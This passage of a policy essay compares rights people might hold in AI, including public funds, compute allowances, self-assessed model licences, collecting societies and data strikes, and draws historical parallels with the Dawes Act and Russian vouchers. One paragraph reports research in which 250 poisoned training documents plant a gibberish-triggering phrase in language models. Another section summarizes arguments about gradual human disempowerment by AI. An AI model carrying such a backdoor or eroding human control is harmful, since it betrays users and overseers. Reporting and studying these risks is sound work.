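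Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Schneier (2026) warn in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that public ownership would make the government more likely to serve AI companies. They cite Norway's fund, whose stakes in oil companies haven't led those companies to adopt greener policies. But the fund usually owns only a few percent of a company, so it was never likely to control one. Equinor is a better example, because the Norwegian state owns two-thirds of the oil company and it still drills for oil. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

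Nathan Sanders and Schneier want governments to raise money through taxes, such as one on data centers' energy use, and to influence AI by building their own models. Swiss universities have released such a model, Apertus, though it is less capable than the leading commercial models. Taxes don't fully remove the conflict of interest, because a government that taxes AI companies still gains when they grow. The federal corporate income tax already takes 21 percent of their taxable profits. But a government that only taxes a company has no vote on its decisions and no shares whose value it would want to protect.

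### A slice of computing power

Altman suggested a different asset on a podcast in May 2024, saying that everyone might get "universal basic compute" instead of a universal basic income. Each person would receive a slice of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model, which they could use, sell, or donate to a cause such as cancer research. A self-employed bookkeeper, for example, might use hers to process clients' receipts.

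Compute is easier to sell than data because it is scarce, and a company that needs more has to pay someone for it. An allowance of compute could also be worth more than cash if AI companies stopped selling their best models to the public, because it could give people a legal right to time on those models. But the allowance would have to include the models, since most people can't do much with a chip alone.

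The resale price would depend on how the law defined the allowance. Suppose the law had promised everyone a billion tokens of AI text a year. At GPT-4's price in mid-2023, that would have been worth $60,000. By late 2025, DeepSeek charged $420 for a billion tokens from a better model. Cheaper AI is good for people who use their allowance, but people who planned to live on selling it would have lost almost all of that income.

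An allowance of time on a particular chip would also lose value. Eugene Cheah, who co-founded an AI hosting company, reported in October 2024 that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chip had fallen from about $8 an hour to about $2. Shortages can raise rental prices for a while, but newer chips eventually do the same work for less.

A fixed share of all the computing power in the country would hold its value better, because it would include new chips as companies installed them. Suppose the United States had 10 million H100 chips and reserved a tenth of their time for the public. Each person would get about 26 hours a year, worth about $51 at $2 an hour. Many people would want to sell their hours, and the main buyers would be the companies that owned the chips. Sellers would probably have to pay brokers. A tax on data centers could fund cash payments without that expense.

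People who want a share of the income from hardware would probably do better with stock in the companies that own it. Those companies can use their profits to replace old chips, whereas an allowance on a single chip loses value as the chip ages.

No country appears to have given every citizen a tradable allowance of compute. The closest programs subsidize particular users. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers that cover up to 80 percent of what companies pay to rent computing power. That September, Estonia started giving about 20,000 secondary-school students access to AI tools. These programs may help people use AI, but they don't give displaced workers an income.

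### Naming a price for a model

Under partial common ownership, a company could keep an AI model only while it paid the public a regular fee. The company would name a price for the model, pay a fee based on that price, and have to sell to anyone who offered that price. A lower price would reduce the fee but make it more likely that someone would buy the model. Posner and Weyl proposed this system for property in general in *Radical Markets*, and RadicalxChange has considered it for powerful AI models.

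For example, suppose a model is worth $10 billion to the company that runs it. The company names a price of $P$ billion. The chance that somebody will take the model at that price within a year is $q(P) = (16-P)/30$, which falls as the price rises. If the yearly fee is a fraction $\tau$ of the price, the company's expected value, in billions, is

$$10 + q(P)\,(P-10) - \tau P$$

The middle term is what the company expects to gain or lose from a forced sale, and the last term is the fee. The expression is largest when $P = 13 - 15\tau$.

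| Yearly fee | Price the company names | Chance of losing the model | Amount of the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $13 billion | 10% | $0 |
| 10% | $11.5 billion | 15% | $1.15 billion |
| 20% | $10 billion | 20% | $2 billion |
| 30% | $8.5 billion | 25% | $2.55 billion |

With no fee, the company asks $13 billion for a model worth $10 billion to it, so a rival that could have earned $12 billion from the model doesn't buy it. With a 20 percent fee, the company names the model's true value. With a 30 percent fee, it names too low a price and may lose the model to a rival that would make worse use of it. The government would have to set the fee close to the chance of a sale, but it probably wouldn't know that chance in advance. The fee also discourages improvements. If the company made its model $1 billion more valuable, it would have to either name a higher price and pay a higher fee, or risk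 having to sell the improved model at the old price.

The threat to buy has to be real. RadicalxChange points to Taiwan, which used a similar system for land from 1954 to 1977, with the government as the only possible buyer. To make the same threat for AI models, a government would need billions of dollars on hand. Unlike land, a model can be copied, so the government would also have to make sure the old owner didn't keep using it. Companies replace their models often, so a price could be out of date within months.

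Letting anyone buy a powerful model could be dangerous, so RadicalxChange would have a public trust own the model permanently and license it to companies that had passed a safety review. A competitor could take over the license by paying the price the current holder had set. But RadicalxChange concedes that the highest bidder may just be the company that can make the most money from the model, which isn't necessarily what the public wants. Under its plan, the government would first decide which uses to allow.

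Even if the scheme worked perfectly, the $2 billion fee in the example would come to about $6 a year for each American, the same as they would get from a 5 percent stake in OpenAI. The scheme would do more to change who runs powerful models than to replace wages.

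## Who gains power from each kind of right?

Income and power don't always go together. An Alaskan receives a dividend every year but can't stop anyone from drilling for oil.

Who gains power from a right depends on who can refuse a use, who sets the terms, and who still holds the right after ten years. The last is the easiest to overlook because a new right usually starts out with the people it is meant to help. The United States once divided reservation land among people who could later sell it, and Russia did the same with its state companies.

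### Allotment under the Dawes Act

The Dawes Act of 1887 let the US president split Native American reservations into individual plots. Supporters thought private ownership would turn Native Americans into settled farmers, and many also wanted reservation land for settlers, railroads and mines. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, Native landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

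Families never had the chance to sell most of this land. Once they had received their plots, the government treated the rest of the reservation as "surplus" and opened it to settlers and companies. Native Americans lost about 60 million acres this way, and another 27 million after later laws made it easier for plots to change hands. So the division itself caused more than two-thirds of the loss. A legislature that turned online text into individual rights would also have to choose what to leave out, such as posts whose authors nobody can identify.

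The original law protected the plots by having the government hold each one in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it and the county couldn't tax it. Congress then weakened this protection. In 1902 it let heirs sell land they inherited, and in 1906 it let the secretary of the interior end a trust early if he judged the owner "competent." He did this by issuing a fee patent, a document that gave the owner full title.

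In *I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, the historian Christian McMillen (2025) counts more than 32,000 fee patents, covering 4.2 million acres, issued between 1906 and 1920. The government issued about 10,000 of them without the recipients' consent. In 1908 officials found that 60 percent of the people with fee patents had lost their land. That share fell to about 30 percent when officials checked applicants more carefully, but a new commissioner abandoned that caution after 1913.

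Owners with full title had to pay property tax, and many had land but no cash. They mortgaged the land to pay the tax, fell behind on the mortgage, and sold or lost the land. A Kiowa woman named Tsomah, who signed her statement with a thumbprint, said she had sold her land because she owed taxes and debts and didn't know how she would buy groceries. The government had not provided farm equipment or training, and much of the land was poor for crops. Some owners couldn't read English. Others thought their land was still in trust until the county auctioned it for unpaid tax. At the Otoe agency, the government's superintendent and clerk worked with a land dealer to get two dozen people to apply for full title, and charged them for the paperwork.

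The obvious remedy is to forbid sales, as Congress roughly did in 1934 when it froze the remaining trust plots. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, used satellite images to compare these plots with neighboring ones under full title, and found that land with full title was 13 percent more likely to be developed and had 35 percent more area in cultivation. They estimate that full title adds between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre. Owners can't easily borrow against land they can't sell, and after several generations of inheritance a plot may have so many owners that they struggle to agree on what to do with it.

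The satellite data don't show whether the original family kept the land, so they can't establish that families did better with full title. Land that tribes own collectively may be the most useful comparison. Since 1974, it and land with full title have pulled ahead of the frozen individual plots in development at about the same rate. This suggests that a group can keep an asset off the market without leaving it idle.

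### Russia's vouchers

Russia gave its citizens a claim on state companies in 1992. About 144 million people received a voucher with a face value of roughly $25, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. The vouchers' total face value was about $3.6 billion. Holders could sell their vouchers or, until the end of June 1994, exchange them for shares in their own employers, use them to bid for shares at a public auction, or hand them to an investment fund.

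The program transferred property very quickly. Lieberman and Nellis report in *Russia* (1995) that between 12,000 and 14,000 medium-sized and large companies had passed into private ownership by the deadline, and that 40 million people owned shares in companies or funds. That is a little over a quarter of those who had received vouchers. According to The Moscow Times, 30 percent of Russians polled near the end of the program said they had sold their vouchers for cash, 12 percent said they had given them away, and 12 percent said they had done nothing with them.

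Some people sold because they were poor, after prices rose about 26-fold in 1992 and wiped out most families' savings. Poor information also mattered, since few people had ever owned a share or could judge what a truck factory was worth. Some gave their vouchers to unlicensed funds whose directors disappeared with the money. According to Gateway to Russia's *How privatization changed the Soviet economy 30 years ago*, only 136 of 646 funds ever paid a dividend.

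Even an honest fund got far less for each voucher than a company's own managers and workers did. *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* calculates that funds collected 23.2 percent of the vouchers but obtained only 5.7 percent of the ownership. The funds had to bid in open auctions, while managers and workers could buy shares much more cheaply in closed ones.

Workers who kept their shares didn't gain much control either. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), who favored privatization, cite two small surveys in which managers and workers together owned 61 and 70 percent of their companies. Some managers borrowed from the company to buy more shares. When outside investors challenged them, managers rigged shareholder votes, refused to record share sales in the company's register, and threatened to fire workers who voted against them. Workers who need their jobs can't easily vote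 against their managers, even when they have the legal right to.

Boycko and colleagues nonetheless saw an advantage in letting people sell vouchers, because investors could then build stakes large enough to challenge bad managers. These sales also concentrated ownership. Seven investors bought 28 percent of ZIL, a truck maker, at an auction of 30 percent of its shares. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000), who had also supported rapid privatization, later concluded in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* that it tends to produce massive self-dealing by managers and controlling shareholders in countries without good institutions to prevent such abuse.

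The distribution of shares to individuals through vouchers, which RadicalxChange blames for creating Russia's oligarchs, was only partly responsible. Several of the largest fortunes came from a separate program in 1995, in which the government pledged shares in a dozen companies to well-connected bankers in return for loans and then failed to repay the loans. Ordinary voucher holders had no part in that program. But the vouchers didn't give most families lasting wealth. An analysis on the economics site VoxEU finds no significant long-run rise in the financial assets of Russian households, apart from what a small group held offshore.

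In both countries, people with little cash sold to people who could wait, which supports limits on sales. But a ban on selling would not have saved the surplus land or stopped a Russian manager from threatening his staff.

### When a society holds the rights

Collective licensing avoids some of these problems, since members don't each have to negotiate or decide when to sell. It also moves power to whoever runs the licensing organization. Music collecting societies have worked this way for more than a century, with mixed results.

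Voting power in collecting societies often depends on earnings. GEMA, the German society that sued OpenAI over song lyrics, has long reserved full voting membership for people who have earned enough in royalties. The great majority of its members have voted only through a limited number of delegates. A society that collected royalties for AI training and copied this rule would give little say to someone who had written a few hundred forum posts, though there is a case for giving more votes to people with more at stake.

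The people who control a collecting society can also influence how it divides the money. VG Wort, the German society for writers, used to give publishers a standard share, up to half, of certain payments. After the author Martin Vogel sued, Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2016 that the society had no right to give publishers money that belonged to authors. Parliament later let publishers take part again, with at least two-thirds going to authors by default. In Spain, police investigated claims that members of the society SGAE had registered slightly altered versions of old music as new work, then collected large royalties when television channels played it in the middle of the night. The international confederation of collecting societies expelled SGAE for a year in 2019. We can't tell from these cases how common abuse is, because scandals attract more attention than decades of correct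 payments.

Songwriters in the United States don't own BMI, one of their two main societies. Radio broadcasters founded it in 1939 as an alternative to ASCAP. In February 2024 its owners sold it to a group led by New Mountain Capital, a private equity firm, and set aside $100 million of the proceeds for songwriters and publishers. The songwriters still held the rights to their songs and could leave, but they had no vote on the sale.

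A collecting society may also be unable to refuse a license. Under an antitrust settlement with the government, ASCAP has to license any radio station that asks, and a federal judge sets the fee if the two sides can't agree. This prevents a society with millions of songs from demanding whatever it likes, but it also means that a songwriter who joins largely gives up the right to refuse radio stations in return for a right to be paid.

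Some of these problems have workable solutions. Since 2014, EU law has required societies to let members withdraw their rights with no more than six months' notice and to pay out most royalties within nine months of the end of the financial year. The right to leave is probably more important, because a badly run society then risks losing members. But it works poorly if there is only one society, or if the law makes membership compulsory so that outsiders can't undercut the group.

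### Withholding data

A group that can refuse to share its data might use that data to put pressure on companies, as workers do with their labor. Vincent and his colleagues called this "data leverage" in 2021 and described three tactics: withholding data, corrupting it, and giving it to a company's competitor.

The bargaining power that comes from withholding something depends on what the other side can use instead. In 1941, broadcasters refused to pay the new prices set by ASCAP, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers. For ten months, most American radio stations played music from its rival BMI and songs too old for copyright, including many by Stephen Foster. ASCAP settled for much less than it had demanded.

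The scaling law behind Weyl and Castro Fernandez's pricing method also gives a rough idea of what a data strike could do. If strikers withhold a share $s$ of the data, DeepMind's exponent of 0.28 implies that the part of a model's error that depends on data is multiplied by

$$(1-s)^{-0.28}$$

Losing a tenth of the data increases this part of the error by only 3 percent, while losing half increases it by 21 percent. The formula weights all text equally, so it understates the damage from a strike by the few people with rare expertise.

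These losses affect only the next model. The current one has already learned from the data and keeps running during a data strike, whereas a shipowner loses money from the first day of a dock strike. The company's position still weakens as its data ages. If a fifth of its data went stale every year and everyone stopped supplying more, the data part of the error would be 6 percent higher after one year and 21 percent higher after three, which is longer than most people with rent to pay could hold out.

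Platforms have further advantages because they hold the archive. In June 2023 volunteers closed more than 8,000 Reddit communities, most of them for two days, to protest new charges for access to its data. Reddit threatened to replace moderators who kept their communities closed, and kept the charges. In May 2024, after Stack Overflow made a deal with OpenAI, some users tried to delete or deface their old answers. The site restored the answers and suspended the users.

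Corrupting data takes far fewer people. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents in the training data were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the model, up to 13 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. But sabotage is a poor way to bargain, because an anonymous saboteur can't sign an agreement or promise that others will stop. Sabotage may also harm the model's users or break the law.

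Refusal could still have some force after training if a court ordered the company to delete its model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. But Everalbum was small, and a government would be much more reluctant to destroy a model that hospitals and banks relied on. Data leverage is therefore strongest before a company has copied the data, when few others can supply it, and when the company will soon need more.

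### A state that no longer needs its workers

If people can no longer gain leverage by withholding labor or data, they depend on the state to protect whatever they own. That protection may be unreliable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments and economies without any sudden takeover by AI. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine from the same year, makes a similar argument and compares AI to the oil wealth that lets some governments neglect their people.

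Applied to property, the argument goes like this:

1. States look after their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens do the work, pay the taxes, and serve as the soldiers and police who can refuse an order.
2. AI may come to do most of this work. The state would then get its money from AI companies and its security from machines.
3. Citizens would lose their strongest threats. A strike would stop nothing, a tax revolt would cost the government little, and automated surveillance could break up a protest before it grew.
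4. A property right is worth something only if the state will enforce it.
5. So people whose work nobody needs would hold their property at the mercy of a state with less reason to protect it.

Kulveit and colleagues mostly argue for the first three steps. They point out that states have seized property and revoked rights many times, but even the worst governments needed their people and collapsed if they failed them too badly, a limit that AI might remove.

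Their main evidence for the first step is the behavior of rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Political scientists disagree about how much oil itself weakens democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over more than a century, found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make governments less democratic. Michael Ross has found that oil did make them less democratic from about 1980, after many governments had taken control of the industry. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The danger therefore seems greater where institutions are already weak.

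The second step is still a long way off. Income and payroll taxes on individuals supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and nearly all police and soldiers are human. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption behind such scenarios, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose their influence. Voters who saw mass layoffs coming might restrict AI while they still had the power.

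The argument raises a problem for public equity. A government that owned half of the leading AI companies could fund itself from its share of their profits, which would make it more like a rentier state. Some economists have proposed paying oil revenue directly to citizens and then taxing some of it back. Doing the same with AI profits would at least force the government to ask citizens for the money. That is one reason to prefer a fund that must pay dividends to citizens over one whose income goes into the general budget.

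### Votes, courts and other owners

The best reply to the argument is that people who lose their jobs keep their votes. Retired people already depend on the state, do little paid work and can't usefully strike, but politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. The history of allotment supports this reply, since many Native Americans were not citizens until 1924 and some states kept them from voting for decades afterward. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could continue while mattering less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to write laws too complicated for voters to follow, and would face weaker consequences for ignoring the election result. The comparison with retired people is also imperfect, because they have working children and human officials send out their pensions. Nobody has yet tested how well votes protect people when almost nobody works.

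Constitutions offer a second protection. The US government normally has to pay for property it takes, and courts sometimes enforced property rights even for Native Americans. In 1912 the Supreme Court held in *Choate v. Trapp* that Congress could not take away a tax exemption attached to allotted land. Three Coeur d'Alene landowners, Philip Wildshoe, Morris Antelope and Anasta Smo, refused their fee patents and the tax bills that followed, and an appeals court ruled in 1923 that the government had needed their consent to issue the patents.

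But few others could use the victory. McMillen explains that the Indian Office left owners to prove they had not consented, and treated anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land as having given up any claim. Thousands of people had mortgaged or sold their land because they needed money for the tax. In *Bordeaux v. Hunt* (1985), a federal district judge in South Dakota noted that some owners had lost land to pay state taxes that the state had no legal power to charge. A constitutional right is worth much less to someone who needs money before a court rules. The Sioux waited until 1980 for the Supreme Court to uphold compensation for the Black Hills, which the government had taken in 1877.

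Owners also have a shared interest in secure property. If a government confiscated the shares of a million displaced workers, pension funds and billionaires would fear losing theirs too. This shared interest protects poorer owners only if the same law covers rich and poor. Governments have often taken one group's property while making another's safer. English enclosure ended villagers' use of the commons and gave their landlords firmer title, and the allotment of tribal land in the United States did much the same for white settlers. A displaced worker's ordinary shares, held through the same registers as everyone else's, would be safer than a special "data entitlement" that only displaced workers had, because wealthy owners would have no reason to defend the entitlement and AI companies would want to stop paying for it.

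### Six rights compared

Of the six kinds of right, individual data rights give their holders the least power. A holder can refuse to supply new data but can't take back what a company has already learned. In the 73 public data deals, nearly all the known payments went to intermediaries. A style right would give an artist more power to refuse, but she would lose it once a picture agency required her to sign the right away as a condition of work.

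A likeness right is harder to lose if the law forbids its sale, as the NO FAKES Act would during a person's lifetime. A long exclusive license could still give a company control over another person's identity, which is Rothman's concern.

Public equity gives power to citizens as a group, and each citizen's share of that power is tiny. In Senator Sanders's plan, a politically appointed commission would cast the votes. The stakes the US government already holds give little reason for optimism about public control. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, support public ownership but complain that the Trump administration took a tenth of Intel and stakes in many other companies with little or no public debate. Participants in a RadicalxChange discussion worried that collective funds become less trustworthy as they grow, and that people who are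 paid to own AI might stop objecting to how companies use it.

Compute shares give their holders something scarce, but keeping a few hours of computing time off the market wouldn't stop any company from using AI. The right would also depend on machines run by the owners of data centers.

The ratings below are judgments about how each right would probably work for somebody who isn't famous and has little savings.

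| Right | Who can refuse? | Who sets the terms? | Who holds it after ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual data rights | **Weak.** The holder, but only for data nobody has copied yet | **Weak.** The buyer or platform | **Weak.** Often a platform or employer, through a standard contract |
| Style rights | **Medium.** The artist, until she signs the right away | **Weak.** Catalog owners and AI companies | **Weak** if she can sell it, **strong** if she can't |
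| Likeness rights | **Strong** against replicas, **none** against invented performers | **Weak** alone, **medium** with a union | **Strong** where the law forbids a sale, though a license can tie it up for years |
| Collective licensing | **Medium.** The group, if antitrust law allows it and few people stay outside | **Medium.** The society's board, or a judge if talks fail | **Medium.** The members, if they are free to leave |
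| Public equity | **Medium.** The fund's managers, but no individual citizen | **Medium.** Elected politicians and the people they appoint | **Strong** for the fund's shares, **weak** for the yearly payment |
| Compute shares | **Weak.** The holder can keep her own hours but can't block anyone else's use | **Weak.** Data-center owners and resale brokers | **Medium** for a fixed share of all computing power, **weak** for time on one chip |
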